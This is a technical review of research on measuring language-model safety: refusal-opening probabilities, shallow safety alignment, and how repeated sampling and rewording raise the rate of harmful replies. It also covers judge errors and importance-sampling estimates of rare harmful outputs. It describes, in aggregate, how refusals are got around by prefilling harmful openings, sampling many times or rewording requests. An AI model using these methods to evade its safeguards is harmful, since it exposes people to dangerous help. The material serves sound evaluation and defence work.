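Epifantsev and colleagues cite evidence from Gringras (2026) that format changes safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The open form raised the rate of safe answers from 33.7% to 53.3% on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views. It also raised scores by 5.7 points on a test of truthfulness and 4.8 points on a test of social bias, but lowered accuracy on MMLU by 9.2 points.

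The format also changed which model looked safer. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57.1% vs. 42.1%), but Opus scored higher in open form (75.0% vs. 60.0%).

Gringras didn't use token probabilities. Software extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice replies, while another model judged the open ones. The question and the grading method changed together, as Gringras acknowledges, so the 5 to 20 points can't be attributed to the format alone. The studies therefore measure different things:

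| Comparison | What changed | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Both 2024 studies by Wang and colleagues | Letter probabilities or written answer, after the same prompt | How the evaluator reads the answer |
| Epifantsev and colleagues, open or multiple-choice form | Options, instruction and way of detecting refusals | Mainly the format of the question |
| Epifantsev and colleagues, with or without the letter-only instruction | Only the instruction | The demand for a bare letter |
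| Gringras | Format and grading method | Neither one separately |

An evaluator can remove the first effect by reading the written answer. The second would remain even if the evaluator read every answer correctly, because the model does write "C" when told to give only a letter. That answer is a good prediction of what the model writes after the same prompt. It gives no lower bound on the probability of a safe reply to a user who asks the question in open-ended form, because changing the prompt changes the probabilities of the replies.

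### What option scores can measure

Bypassing refusals can be an advantage when testing knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks this knowledge, and attackers can sometimes get around refusals. The benchmark therefore takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

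The researchers used the test to evaluate unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Unlearning cut the accuracy of the open model Yi-34B on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that still knew the answers but had learned to refuse could show a similar drop, so the researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy was also similar on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge.

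Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Multiple-choice questions are also limited even as tests of knowledge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes the long-standing criticism that such questions test whether someone can rank or check given answers, which is easier than producing one.

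Researchers sometimes use the scores to measure behavior anyway. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) counts a correct answer to a WMDP biology question as unsafe behavior. By that standard, a knowledgeable model that refuses every hazardous request looks as unsafe as an equally knowledgeable one that answers them all. A model that knows little biology looks safe, even if it tries to help every attacker.

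Refusal rates from multiple-choice tests are also easy to misread. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four models on WMDP questions and found refusals from only one, gpt-oss-120b, on 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. These rates describe only how the model responds to multiple-choice questions. To find out how often it would refuse a user, an evaluator would have to remove the options and the instruction to answer with a letter, sample several replies to each question, and read them.

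## Do the first tokens of a reply show whether the whole reply will be safe?

The first tokens often show whether a reply will be safe, because chat models refuse in a few stock phrases and seldom go on to answer. In one model trained to start each reply with a token for either refusing or answering, 97% of the replies that started with the refusal token were refusals. The signal is weaker when a prompt is designed to get around refusals. In a test of 720 replies to such prompts, the first five tokens distinguished harmful replies from the others with an AUROC of 0.77. For 94 of the 285 harmful replies, the early tokens wrongly predicted a refusal.

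### The probability of a refusal opening

A model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one refusal can be tiny. The probability of an opening avoids this problem because it covers every reply that begins that way. For example, the probability that a reply starts with "I" is the total probability of all replies that start with "I", and the model computes it in a single forward pass.

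Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this as a quick measure of refusal. For each family of models, they chose the set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens most likely to begin a refusal and added up their probabilities at the start of the reply to a prompt $q$:

$$r = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p(t \mid q)$$

For Llama 3 and Gemma, the set contains only "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen, it also contains "As", as in "As an AI". The researchers converted $r$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, which are positive when $r$ is above one half. They dropped harmful prompts with negative log-odds and harmless prompts with positive log-odds from their test sets.

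The link between $r$ and safety depends on what happens after the opening. Let $a$ be the probability that a reply with a refusal opening turns out safe, and $b$ the same probability for all other replies. For a model sampled at temperature 1,

$$P(\text{safe} \mid q) = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Using $r$ as the probability of a safe reply assumes that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. If $a$ is 1 but $b$ is greater than 0, $r$ is a lower bound on that probability. The score of a single safe text is also a lower bound, but $r$, unlike that score, can realistically come close to 1.

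Researchers still use such measures. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too often, adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of longer openings, including "I cannot" and "I'm not able".

### How well do openings match actual refusals?

Arditi and colleagues say that the most accurate way to detect a refusal is to generate the full reply and assess it. Their evidence for the first-token shortcut is a chart in which it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones for Gemma 2B. They don't report how often the shortcut agreed with assessments of full replies.

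Other early evidence has the same gap. *SDialog* (2025) finds that after harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token. After harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", with an average probability of 0.26. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used the probabilities of many possible first tokens to sort about 3,000 chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation. Their F1 score for refusals was at least 0.987 for all seven models. This score combines the share of refusals found with the share of chats flagged as refusals that were refusals.

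However, Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if its last request was harmful, whether or not the tested model refused. The score therefore shows that first-token probabilities reveal the type of request. Some ordinary requests, such as one to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence given, also landed near the refusals because they lacked necessary information. For the two reasoning models, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section before reading the first token, so those results may not hold when the models reason first.

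Epifantsev and colleagues compared the openings of the models' own replies with the full replies. As the previous section reported, nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals opened with "I", but so did 1.7% of its other replies. Because non-refusals were about nine times as common as refusals, only about 87% of replies starting with "I" were refusals. For Qwen3-8B, which refused far less often, only about 60% of replies starting with "I" or "As" were refusals. The comparison is also partly circular, because a reply that declined without a stock phrase such as "I cannot" counted as an answer.

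Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) ran a stricter test in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They had Llama-3.2-3B write full replies to 11,000 prompts, then labelled the replies using a language model and human review. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals, yet the probability of that phrase ranked refused prompts above answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample.

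That figure may be too low. Habibi and colleagues report that the phrase had a very low log-probability even on prompts the model refused, and they used cutoffs of around −28 to predict refusals. A log-probability of −28 means a probability of less than one in a trillion, which is hard to reconcile with a model that regularly writes "I can't". One possible explanation is that the researchers scored the phrase in a slightly different context from the one in which the model replied.

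### When the opening and the reply disagree

Even a perfect predictor of refusal would not perfectly predict safety. Arditi and colleagues give an example of a reply that refuses to help with an illegal task, then outlines how to do it. A search for refusal phrases counts this reply as a refusal, but a safety classifier labels it unsafe. Such replies lower $a$ in the equation.

Safe replies without a refusal opening raise $b$. In another of their examples, a model asked for proof that the Earth is flat starts with "I'm happy to help!" and then explains that the Earth is round. The researchers had altered the models in both examples to suppress refusals, so the examples don't show how common these replies are in normal use.

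Judges need explicit rules for what counts as a refusal. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the judge counts a reply as a refusal if it deflects without giving any substance, or if it stays on topic but leaves out the details someone would need to cause harm. The second kind of reply can start like an ordinary answer, so the probability of "I cannot" may be a weak predictor of whether the reply is safe. The prompt can also remove the usual opening, for example by telling the model to answer with only a letter.

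### A special token for refusals

Developers can train a model to begin each reply with a label, rather than rely on whichever words it happens to use. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added one special token to the start of every refusal in the training data and another to the start of every ordinary answer. The trained model, based on Llama 3 8B, writes one of these tokens before the rest of its reply.

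A developer can set a threshold so that the system inserts the refusal token whenever the token's probability exceeds it. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more often without further training. With a threshold of 0.1, the refusal rate for unsafe requests rose from 99.5% to 100%, but the rate for similar-looking requests that the model should have answered rose from 13.3% to 22.8%.

Jain and colleagues caution that the refusal token does not guarantee a refusal. They used a language model to judge replies to 1,379 test questions, many of which called for a refusal for reasons other than safety, such as missing information. The published counts cover 1,371 of them:

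| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | 1,019 | 29 |
| Response token | 46 | 277 |

The model refused 97% of the time after the refusal token and 14% of the time after the response token. Many of the 29 exceptions involved questions about the model's own opinions or feelings. The model typically said it had no opinions and then summarized what experts think, which Jain and colleagues consider appropriate. Some exceptions may also be errors by the judge, whose labels matched human labels on about 91% of a sample.

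The token's probability is less reliable as an estimate of how often the model will refuse. Its calibration error for judged refusals was 0.27, and rescaling only reduced it to 0.23. A token probability of 0.5 therefore doesn't reliably mean a 50% chance of refusal, and developers need labelled replies to choose a suitable threshold.

### Safety training concentrated on the first tokens

First tokens are so informative partly because safety training changes them the most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma 7B chat model started with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

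The researchers also tested base models, which had no safety training, and supplied the first words of each reply. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had already learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it more likely to begin a reply with a refusal.

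To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to each chat model and its base model. At every position, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ:

$$D_i = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x_{<i}) \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x_{<i})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in a harmful answer, where the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without safety training. When the researchers gave the chat models the start of a harmful answer to continue, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50% as the given part grew longer.

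Qi and colleagues trace this to training. People who write example replies rarely start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In later training, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own replies, and its replies to harmful requests almost always open with a refusal, so it is rarely trained to recover from a harmful opening.

For a model like this, $a$ is high and $b$ is low, so $r$ predicts safety well under the conditions in which it was measured. But each percentage point drop in $r$, the probability of a refusal opening, lowers the probability of a safe reply by $a - b$ percentage points, or nearly a full point. A measurement of $r$ on plain requests is therefore little evidence of safety under prompts or sampling settings that change the opening.

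Other training methods can move the decision later in the reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens. This should raise $b$, so a first-token measure would underestimate the model's safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as concentrated on the first few tokens. In its own method, the model first writes an assessment and then a token that determines whether it will help. Training affects the whole assessment, most strongly near that decision token, so an evaluator would have to look there instead of at the first word.

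### How the signal changes during a reply

If a model can change course, it makes sense to keep watching after the first token. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, did this by comparing the logits of tokens associated with helping, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", with those of tokens associated with refusing, such as "Sorry" and "cannot". At each step $t$, they averaged the ten highest logits in each group and subtracted:

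$$S_t = \mu_{\text{help}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

A negative value means refusal tokens dominate. The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three ways of getting around refusals, using 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. A safety classifier judged 285 of the 720 replies harmful.

| What the researchers measured | AUROC for harmful replies |
|---|---|
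| Margin before the first token | 0.680 |
| Average margin over the first three tokens | 0.723 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| Average margin over the whole reply | 0.758 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 |

The margin becomes a better predictor of safety over the first five tokens, but averaging it over the whole reply brings no further improvement. It is only slightly better than a keyword search, and the confidence intervals overlap. Its five-token AUROC also varied widely across individual combinations of model and method, from 0.52 to 0.96, and two of the three results for Qwen2.5-7B were close to chance.

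Park and colleagues also tested a simple rule that stops a reply and substitutes a refusal if the margin has not turned negative within five tokens. This cut the share of harmful replies from 39.6% to 13.1%, or from 285 to 94. The rule made no difference for harmful requests at the end of a longer conversation, which produced 41 harmful replies across the four models. It misses a harmful reply only if refusal tokens dominated at some point in the first five steps, so in all 94 remaining replies the model leaned toward refusal early on and then helped anyway.

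One possible reason is that the study breaks phrases such as "I can't help" into separate tokens and ignores their order, so common word pieces can count as signs of refusal even when the sentence isn't a refusal. Another is that the reply did begin cautiously. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

The rule never stopped a reply to a plain harmless question, but it stopped 46% of replies to harmless requests written in the same unusual format as the harmful ones. Adding a condition on the margin before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. Part of the signal therefore comes from how a prompt is written rather than what it asks for. The method also needs probabilities for more than the top 20 tokens at each step, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

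### Estimating the risk from a partial reply

The same beginning can lead to a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, therefore set out to predict a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Their target is the chance that a reply will turn out unsafe, given the prompt $q$ and the first $k$ tokens:

$$C_k = P(\text{unsafe full reply} \mid q, y_{\le k})$$

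This is the kind of quantity that $a$ and $b$ describe, but for a particular partial reply. To estimate it, the researchers let a model write the first $k$ tokens and then sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens each at temperature 1. A judge model classified each full reply as safe or unsafe. The partial reply's label was the fraction judged unsafe, so 4 unsafe replies out of 16 gave a label of 0.25.

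They then trained a predictor, built on Qwen3-8B, to output this number. Its input is the prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first $k$ positions, weighted by their probabilities. Training penalizes the predictor when its output differs from the sampled share of unsafe replies, which pushes its predictions towards calibrated probabilities. After training, it does not need the 16 continuations.

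The training data came from 3,000 harmful prompts and partial replies of 5 to 15 tokens, and the tests used new prompts from the same three datasets. Given ten tokens of a reply from Qwen3-8B, the predictor had a calibration error of 0.025 on one dataset, compared with 0.098 for the best existing method. Its largest calibration error in the main comparison was 0.099, for Llama 3 8B on a different dataset. The existing methods had not been trained on these labels, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of training for this target.

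Sampling noise accounts for part of the remaining error. Estimates from 16 continuations differed from estimates from 128 by about 0.07 (root mean square), a mean squared error of 0.005. The predictor's Brier score in the same setting was 0.014, so noise in the labels could explain roughly a third of it.

Huang and colleagues also tested the predictor on models it wasn't trained on. They trained it on replies from Qwen3-8B and applied it to two other models, using prompts from one dataset. They compared it with a version that received the tokens of the partial reply instead of the probabilities of the alternatives. Lower is better for both measures.

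| Model writing the reply | Brier score, with probabilities | Brier score, tokens only | Calibration error, with probabilities | Calibration error, tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The predictor transfers well to the other two models, although its low numbers for Gemma are less impressive because an existing safety filter already had a Brier score of 0.010 on that model. The probabilities help most with Llama. For the other two models, the tokens alone do nearly as well and give a slightly lower calibration error. Much of the predictor's success therefore comes from learning what usually follows a given prompt and opening, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

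Giving the predictor more tokens helped only a little. On Qwen3-8B, the Brier score improved from 0.017 after 5 tokens to 0.016 after 20. This fits the early warning Park and colleagues found, but the predictor also uses the prompt, so some of the information may have come from there rather than from the reply.

The probabilities also depend on the judge. On replies that the dataset's annotations marked as safe, ProbGuard's judge disagreed 5.8% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5. A predicted risk of 10% means about 10% of continuations would fail the test used by ProbGuard's judge, and a stricter judge could reject many more.

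The researchers used the predictor to stop risky replies after ten tokens. They tested it on Qwen3-8B with two collections of prompts designed to get around refusals, neither of which was part of the training data. The share of harmful replies fell from 54% to 0.8% on one collection and from 38% to 0.7% on the other. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless replies the same cutoff would interrupt.

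## How often do models whose most likely reply is safe produce an unsafe one?

An unsafe reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can't reveal that reply because it produces the same safe text every time. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests, and greedy decoding produced a harmful reply to between 0.3% and 16.6% of them, depending on the model. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Mistakes by the automatic judge explain part of this increase, but probably not most of it.

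### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each reply is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a probability of 1 in 10,000, this is 1% after 100 tries, 10% after 1,000 and 95% after 30,000.

By the same formula, an evaluator who sees $n$ safe replies in a row can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. Ten thousand safe replies in a row to a request are therefore compatible with a rate of about 300 unsafe replies per million.

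### Ten thousand replies to the same request

The 313 requests come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that includes a judge model. Angell and colleagues used the requests as written, with no wording designed to get around refusals, and sampled replies at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
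| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the percentage of requests for which the judge rated at least one of the 10,000 replies as harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 74%, so for most of these requests, someone who kept asking would eventually get a harmful reply by the judge's rating. This percentage doesn't measure how often the model helps, because a request counts the same whether one of its replies was harmful or half of them were.

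The number of samples also changes which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. In a separate test on 100 of the requests with 100 samples each, Llama gave harmful replies to 11% of requests and Qwen to 17%.

Which of two models is safer can depend on how many times a user asks. In an invented example, model A has a 1-in-100 chance of giving a harmful reply on 20% of requests, and model B has a 1-in-2,000 chance on 70% of requests. Neither gives harmful replies to the remaining requests. With 100 samples per request, A gives at least one harmful reply to about 13% of requests and B to about 3%. With 10,000 samples, the figures are about 20% for A and 70% for B. B is safer for users who ask once, since on average only 0.035% of its replies are harmful, compared with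 0.2% for A. But someone who asks thousands of times can get harmful replies to far more requests from B.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise with the same judge and 100 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark. The table shows the share of requests, again unmodified, that received at least one harmful reply at temperature 1.

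| Model | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from harmful openings | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The last two models had extra safety training. Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce incoherent text when it encounters unsafe content, and the Llama 2 model comes from Qi and colleagues' work, described in the previous section. Both did much better than the other two, but their rates of unsafe replies still rose about tenfold when the number of replies increased from 1 to 1,000.

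Greedy replies were no safer than sampled ones in this study. Llama 3.1 8B's greedy reply was harmful for 16% of requests, compared with 12% for a single sample. Over all the experiments, including many with prompts optimized to get around refusals, the rates were 16.4% for greedy replies and 14.1% for single samples, which was not a statistically significant difference. The additional harm in the table therefore comes from the number of tries, not from switching to sampling. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 helped only a little, reducing Llama 3.1 8B's figure after 1,000 replies from 71% to 61%.

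### How much of the increase is the judge's fault?

Over thousands of tries, a judge's rare mistakes add up just as a model's do. With 10,000 tries per request, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe replies would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

The judge seldom mistakes Olmo-3-7B's refusals for help. For 82% of the requests, it flagged none of the model's 10,000 replies to each. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate on Olmo's replies could be at most about 2 in 100,000. Other models may write more replies that are hard to classify, such as vague answers or refusals that drift into general information.

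The choice of judge can matter a great deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8. With only one reply per request, all three of their automatic methods had found no harmful replies. With 100, the results diverged:

| Method | Requests with at least one harmful reply |
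|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model following StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the replies that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent text with a few words from the request. The keyword method counts these as harmful, which is much of the reason its rate is 100%. Under each of the two strictest methods, the rate still rose from zero to between 40% and 50%.

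Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. They confirmed 59% of the flagged greedy replies. When the judge had flagged only one of several sampled replies, they confirmed 54%, so a single flagged reply is weak evidence that a model has helped with a harmful request.

Several flagged replies to the same request are stronger evidence of harm than one. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one of two flagged replies was harmful would be $1 - 0.46^2$, or 79%, and with five it would be 98%. Beyer and colleagues used this reasoning to correct their results for attacks with 50 samples, and most of those results fell by only a few percentage points.

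It is optimistic to assume that a judge's errors are independent, though, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request may well misclassify similar replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports this concern. It compared the verdicts of four other judges with human labels for 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. Accuracy varied widely between requests, and for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

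The paper concludes that judges perform little better than a coin flip. On plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four judges was right only 45% of the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The replies tested were difficult to judge because one judge had already flagged all of them and the obvious refusals were missing. A judge's accuracy over all replies would be much higher. But flagged replies determine the results of repeated sampling, and a second judge doesn't help much with those.

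These errors are too small to explain the whole increase that Angell and colleagues found. If only 54% of the requests with flagged replies were real failures, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B would drop from 74% to 40%, still 25 times the figure under greedy decoding. The true share could be lower, because a single flagged reply among 10,000 may be less reliable than one among 50. It could be higher, because many requests probably had more than one flagged reply and the judge may have missed others.

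### Estimating probabilities without waiting for rare replies

Angell and colleagues needed more than 15 million replies for their table. They also tested importance sampling, which takes less compute and has long been used by statisticians to estimate the probability of rare events. It works by sampling from a different source in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference.

The other source here is an altered copy of the model that refuses less often. The researchers sample replies from the copy and have the judge rate each one. They then use teacher forcing to compute how probable each reply is under the original model and under the copy. The ratio of the two probabilities is the reply's weight. For $k$ replies $x_1, \dots, x_k$ to a prompt $q$, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is

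$$\hat{P}(\text{harmful} \mid q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid q)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i \mid q)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge rates the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a model can give only three replies to some request, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Original model | Altered copy | Weight if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
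| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | – |
| Harmful reply A | 0.0008 | 0.3 | 0.00267 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The true probability of a harmful reply is 0.001. Ten samples from the original model would contain no harmful reply 99% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Ten samples from the copy might contain five refusals, A three times and B twice. The estimate is then (3 × 0.00267 + 2 × 0.001) / 10, or about 0.001. If A appeared four times and B once, the estimate would be 0.00117, still close to the true value.

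This use of likelihood is sound because only the ratio of a reply's probabilities under the two models matters, even though a harmful reply of a few hundred tokens may have a tiny probability under both. The method draws many whole replies at random and has a judge rate each one, so it doesn't treat any one text as representative of all harmful replies. On average, the weighted sum equals the total probability of all replies the judge would rate harmful, provided the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

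An estimate can still be far off if the copy almost never writes a reply that the original writes more often. If the copy wrote B with a probability of 0.00001, B's weight would be 20. About 99 in 100 sets of 1,000 samples would miss B and give an estimate near 0.0008. The other set would give about 0.021, more than 20 times the true value. The average over many sets would be correct, but an evaluator normally has only one set.

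The researchers therefore used 10% of the requests to choose, for each model, a copy that produced harmful replies often enough without differing too much from the original. For all five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

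It also worked for two kinds of failure on harmless questions: inventing facts and agreeing too readily with the user. The savings were greatest for excessive agreement, the rarer of the two.

Ordinary sampling can check these estimates only where harmful replies are common enough to appear. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful replies. Some of the published estimates are much smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and no direct measurement supports them. These small estimates show that the harmful replies drawn from the copy were extremely unlikely under the original model, but the original might give other harmful replies that the copy rarely wrote.

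The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. The experiments also covered only models that answer without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models, but they didn't test this. The judge would rate only the answer, and the method would weight that rating by the probability of the reasoning and the answer together.

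### Where the approach came from

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier studied how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling. They fed random strings of tokens to small transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model would pick a particular token next. Because they used greedy decoding, the only randomness was in the input.

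"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish how often it produced each token, then chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that make the token more likely, gave the best estimates.

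A second approach fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extended it to the extremes. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example of the rare output, and finding one could be very hard if the model misbehaves only in response to a specific, unknown trigger.

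These experiments differ greatly from the problem of harmful replies, because a developer could block a single unwanted token. Judging whether a long reply is harmful requires reading all of it, and Angell and colleagues later addressed this case.

### Rewording the request

An estimate for one request may not apply to another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to get around refusals, but the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one hateful request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.45.

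The researchers then took the wording with the highest estimate for each of 100 requests and sampled 100 new replies to it.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Each percentage is the share of requests with at least one harmful reply. Because the replies were new, the increase isn't just the result of selecting wordings that happened to get high estimates. The comparison is between the original wording and the worst of 25 alternatives, so it doesn't show that rewording usually makes a reply more harmful. But when many people ask for the same thing, some will use the worst wording.

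### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Because wording matters so much, developers also need to estimate the risk from future requests. If a share $F$ of test requests has a harm probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. For example, if 1% of test requests exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will.

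Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewordings to predict the risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split leaves rewordings of the same request in both groups. The formula also can't predict a failure worse than any in the test set. If no test request exceeds the threshold, $F$ is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, no matter how many new requests arrive.

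Jones and colleagues had developed a method for that situation a year earlier. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous substances, all meant to get the answer. They then tried to use a few hundred of these prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful reply to any single prompt among tens of thousands.

The forecast uses only the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. It converts each prompt's probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for riskier prompts. The researchers assume that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

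$$\log(\text{share of prompts scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten prompts and extend it until it reaches a share of 1 in 100,000. The score at that point is their forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts.

Suppose 1 in 100 prompts has a probability above $10^{-8}$ and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The line predicts exponents of 4.5 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for the riskiest of 100,000, a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400.

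Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line, because the maxima of many distributions converge on one of three shapes, and one of these produces such a line. Jones and colleagues chose that shape partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so whether it applies to harmful replies has to be tested with data.

They tested the forecasts with the three stand-ins for a harmful reply described earlier: the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, the probability of its key word given the words before it, and the share of sampled replies that contain the key word.

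| Stand-in | What they forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | factor of 50 |
| Key word after a supplied opening | Share of prompts above a probability threshold | factor of 6 |
| Sampled replies with the key word | Highest share of such replies among 1,000 to 10,000 prompts | factor of 1.5 |

For the fixed sentence, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000. The average error is much larger than these percentages suggest because some forecasts missed by a huge margin. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method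 based on all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time.

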